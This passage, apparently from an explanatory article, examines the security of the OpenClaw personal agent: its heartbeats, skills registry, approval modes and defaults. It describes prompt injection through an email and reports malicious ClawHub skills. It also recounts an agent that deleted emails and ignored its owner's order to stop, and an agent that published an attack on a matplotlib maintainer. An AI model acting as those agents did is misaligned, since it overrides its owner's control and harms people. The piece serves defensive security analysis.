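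The defaults are much stricter about who may talk to the agent. On most chat apps, an unknown sender gets a short pairing code that expires after an hour, and the Gateway ignores their message until the owner approves them. The Gateway also accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, unless the owner changes this or uses one of the project's container images.

Nobody has published how many owners are programmers, but the project and the companies around it are clearly trying to attract non-programmers. OpenClaw's August post announcing version 2.0 gives the example of a parent whose agent watches the inbox for school emails and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. New users can finish the set-up by talking to the agent. Small businesses and freelancers have used OpenClaw to find customers. In February the founder of ai.com advertised a version that people could use "without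 any technical skills", though Willison (2026) thought the product looked like vaporware.

An OpenClaw maintainer who goes by Shadow had warned anyone who can't use a command line that it was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Version 2.0 makes installation easier for those people but doesn't teach them to judge whether a command is safe. Similarly, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) says that when people build software by describing it to a model, experienced developers may be able to check the result, but others may have difficulty finding its security flaws.

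### Acting without a message

The agents in the earlier sections start work when someone gives them a task. OpenClaw also wakes up by itself. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, the Gateway sends the model a message called a heartbeat. It tells the model to read a checklist in a file named `HEARTBEAT.md`, follow it strictly and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model replies `HEARTBEAT_OK` and the Gateway discards the reply. A checklist might look like this:

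```
# Heartbeat checklist
- Is there a new email from the school?
- Does anything in tomorrow's calendar need preparation?
```

The owner can limit heartbeats to certain hours or turn them off. If the file exists but is empty, the Gateway skips the call. OpenClaw has a separate scheduler for jobs at fixed times, and it saves those jobs so that they survive a restart.

Heartbeats can be expensive because each one may include the whole conversation so far, even though usually nothing has happened since the last one. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat that includes the whole conversation uses about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for one that starts a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that adds up to about 4.8 million tokens with the whole conversation, or at most 240,000 with fresh sessions.

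Jha and colleagues propose a six-level scale for coding agents. At the top level, agents start tasks on their own, while people set the policies and deal with exceptions. An OpenClaw owner who writes a narrow checklist has set a fairly clear policy, but many owners give much looser instructions. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore what it could do and to join websites built for agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening potential matches. *Agents Unleashed* describes another owner who claimed that his agent had obtained a phone number by itself and called him in the morning.

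### Skills

Owners extend OpenClaw with skills. A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which explains in ordinary language how to do a job. The folder may also include scripts. The agent reads the file when it needs it and follows the instructions. Most people find skills on ClawHub, a public registry that listed more than 13,700 of them by 2026.

Installing a skill also puts a stranger's code and instructions on a computer where the agent can run anything. Many skills ask the user to carry out set-up steps too. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, warns that unless the owner sandboxes the agent, the possible damage "is basically your entire system". The local tool servers that developers now attach to coding agents carry a similar risk, but a skill can do harm without containing a program, because a paragraph of English can lead the agent to misuse the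 tools it already has.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way to send

A coding agent working in one project folder can ruin the project, but Codex's standard network block would make it hard for an attacker to get data out through a malicious instruction. OpenClaw's usual jobs require access to private data, text from outsiders and the ability to send messages, a combination security researchers often call the "lethal trifecta".

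Suppose the parent's agent receives an email that appears to come from the school and asks for scans of the family's passports for a trip. If the model treats the email as an instruction, it can find the scans and send them to a stranger. The owner has already given it permission to do every step, so no technical barrier stops it.

The private data makes the theft worthwhile. The owner may have connected email, a calendar and several chat apps, and the agent can also read files on the computer. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, it can remember interactions from weeks or months earlier. That memory is a large part of the appeal because the owner doesn't have to explain who everyone is each time. The owner could instead give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the school's emails to it. The alerts would still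 work, but the agent couldn't do another of the project's showcase jobs, finding the receipt for a father's iPad and telling the owner's brother which model it was.

An attacker can manipulate the agent through text it reads. Pairing codes don't prevent this, because the text can be in an email, web page or attachment that the agent opens for its owner. According to OpenClaw's documentation, prompt injection "is not solved", and the recommended precaution is to have a second agent without tools read such material and pass on a summary. The second agent can't act on the attacker's instructions, but its summary could still include a misleading request. Blocking all outside text would be safer, but then the agent couldn't watch an inbox or look anything up.

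An agent that can send messages can leak the data it reads. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send across different conversations and apps, so something it reads in an email can end up in a WhatsApp chat. The owner could allow the agent to message only them, and send all other messages by hand. Replying to a brother by hand takes a few seconds, but the agent could no longer answer customers overnight. The owner would also have to restrict web access, since a command that can reach the internet can send data without using a chat app.

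| What the owner removes | School alerts | Finding the receipt and replying to the brother | What a malicious email could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Work | Works | Theft of private data, unwanted messages or deleted files |
| Private data, by using a separate mailbox and computer | Work | The agent can't find the receipt | Unwanted messages, but little theft |
| Outside text | Stop | The agent can't read the receipt or the brother's message | Nothing, because the model never sees the email |
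| Sending to anyone except the owner, including over the web | Work | The agent finds the receipt and the owner replies | Deleted files or a misleading message to the owner |

For most households, the last option seems the best tradeoff, because the agent remains nearly as useful and the owner reviews what it sends out. It doesn't protect files from deletion, because an agent with permission to delete them can still do so by mistake.

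OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted owner and warns that if several people can message an agent, each can use all of its permissions. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes how the default session mode puts everyone's conversations into one shared context, where one person's files and access keys become visible to another. OpenClaw's command-line set-up now separates people's direct messages by default, but everyone still shares the agent's permissions. A teenager who can message the family's agent could still ask it for a file from a parent's folder.

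### Three incidents from 2026

The largest incident involved skills. *OpenClaw Security Evolution* (jcmunera.pages.dev) reports that by early February, the security firm Koi Security had found 341 harmful skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%. Another count that month was 1,184, about one package in five. Some of the harmful skills stole data, and others installed malware on Macs. Neither count measures how many people installed a harmful skill, so there could be far fewer or far more victims than harmful skills.

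The maintainers responded quickly by having VirusTotal scan skills, adding a second scanner called ClawScan and blocking downloads of anything flagged as malicious. But Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that nobody had blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Five is a great improvement on the hundreds found earlier, if the two searches were equally thorough, but users still can't treat a skill's presence on ClawHub as evidence that it is safe.

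In the second incident, in February, Meta's director of AI alignment asked her OpenClaw agent to tidy her inbox. It deleted more than 200 emails and kept going after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her Mac to end the program. Approval prompts for shell commands might not have saved the emails, since an agent can also delete them through an email tool. A stop command is dependable only if the host program handles it, because a message such as "stop" may otherwise be more text for the model to interpret.

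In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit showed the program needed to keep checking permissions during long jobs, so that a running job loses access as soon as the owner withdraws it.

The third incident harmed someone who had never installed OpenClaw. In February, an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw proposed a small improvement to the code of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh for "prejudice", as Willison recounts. It is unclear from the post how much the agent's owner had encouraged this. Either way, a sandbox around the owner's files would not have prevented the post, and restoring backups would not have undone the damage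 to Shambaugh's reputation. OpenClaw's maintainers could do little because the program was running on somebody else's computer.

### Who has restricted it

In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to stop banks, state-owned companies and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers. Its stated reasons included leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. The order was not a national ban. Several Chinese cities with large technology or manufacturing industries announced support for businesses built on OpenClaw, and Tencent and Z.ai offered services based on it.

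The distinction makes sense because a clerk has no right to risk the records on a bank's computers. A clerk's agent also reads email from the public all day, which gives attackers many opportunities. Energy use is a weaker reason to single out OpenClaw, since a narrower rule could require heartbeats to be turned off.

Dutch authorities warned that open-source agents could be "Trojan horses" for attackers and called for stronger security, according to *OpenClaw Secure Builds*. The comparison fits the harmful skills well, since users installed them believing they were useful, but it fits the inbox accident less well because no attacker was involved.

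In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based product called ClawPilot inside the company. The two positions are compatible if Microsoft controls what its own version can access. OpenClaw's documentation similarly recommends that teams run it on a dedicated machine or in a container, with separate accounts and no personal Apple, Google or password-manager logins. Installing OpenClaw on a work laptop that is signed in to an employee's private email goes against this advice.

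### The case for OpenClaw

People put up with these risks because the agent does chores that a chat assistant can only explain how to do. The school alert needs access to one inbox, a short list of things to look for and one place to send the result. A programmer could have written something similar years ago, but most parents couldn't, and a fixed program would have had trouble recognising an important email in an unfamiliar format. The receipt job is harder to replace with a fixed program, because it combines a message in one app with a search in another. Nobody has measured how many hours OpenClaw saves, so the main evidence that it is useful is that so many people have kept using it even though it was difficult to install.

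A second reason is control over one's own data. *OpenClaw*, a guide to the program, emphasises that conversations, memory and skills stay on the owner's machine as plain files, and no company hosts them. Version 2.0 moved conversations into a database, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, but the database is local too. The owner can inspect these records, back them up and switch to another company's model without losing them.

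This control is incomplete, because the provider of a hosted model still receives whatever the model reads. An owner can avoid this by running a model on their own computer. But OpenClaw's documentation warns that smaller models are generally easier to manipulate with prompt injection, and recommends the strongest available model for any agent with tools. Few people have a home computer that can run such a model, so most must either share their data with a provider or give a local model access to it and accept a higher risk of prompt injection.

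In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger concedes that nothing that can run tools, hold passwords and install plugins is "safe by default", but also argues that open code made OpenClaw safer by speeding up repairs. There is good evidence that the repairs were fast. The maintainers patched more than 40 vulnerabilities in a little over two weeks in February. Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 more, two rated high and none critical, and the maintainers fixed every one that needed action. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days.

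Open code helps people find mistakes, such as a login check that attackers can bypass, but the lack of approval prompts is deliberate, so auditors won't report it as a bug. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, sandbox or other security rule. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it leaves owners to deal with attacks that use only the permissions they granted.

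### Defaults and safeguards in late 2026

By the end of November 2026 the project had added several ways to restrict the agent, and the default was still to run commands without asking. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes. For an owner who has not made a rule allowing `rm`, they would treat the deletion of `old-laptop` as follows:

| Mode | What happens to `rm -rf ~/old-laptop` |
|---|---|
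| `deny` | The Gateway blocks it, along with every other command |
| `allowlist` | The Gateway blocks it because the owner has not listed it |
| `ask` | The owner gets a prompt |
| `auto` | An automated reviewer allows it once, refuses it or asks the owner |
| `full` (the default) | It runs |

An always-on agent often works when nobody is available to approve its commands. If an approval prompt gets no reply, the Gateway blocks the command unless the owner has chosen otherwise. By default, a job that needs approval at 3 a.m. will fail, which is safe but defeats part of the purpose of an agent that works overnight. The `auto` mode is a compromise for such jobs, though its reviewer is as fallible as those in Codex and Claude Code.

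The agent must also be unable to answer the approval prompts itself, because OpenClaw can control a mouse and keyboard. On a Mac, the program now hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's clicks and typing while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover other automation software on the same machine.

The sandbox is off by default too, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. If the owner turns on the standard container version, commands run without network access or administrator rights. If the owner has asked for the sandbox and it isn't available, the command fails instead of running on the real computer.

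The OpenClaw project describes its default settings as "conservative" and tells owners who keep them that they are "in good shape". That is fair for unknown senders and network attackers, but too generous for the agent's own mistakes and for instructions hidden in an email, since either can lead directly to a command under the defaults. The Register, reviewing version 2.0, also criticised the program for storing passwords unencrypted and concluded that it was easier to install but still not secure by default.

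An owner can make the agent ask before it runs any command they haven't allowed by stopping the Gateway and entering one line:

`openclaw exec-policy preset cautious`

Someone who set up OpenClaw by chatting with it in a browser may never have opened the window where that line goes.
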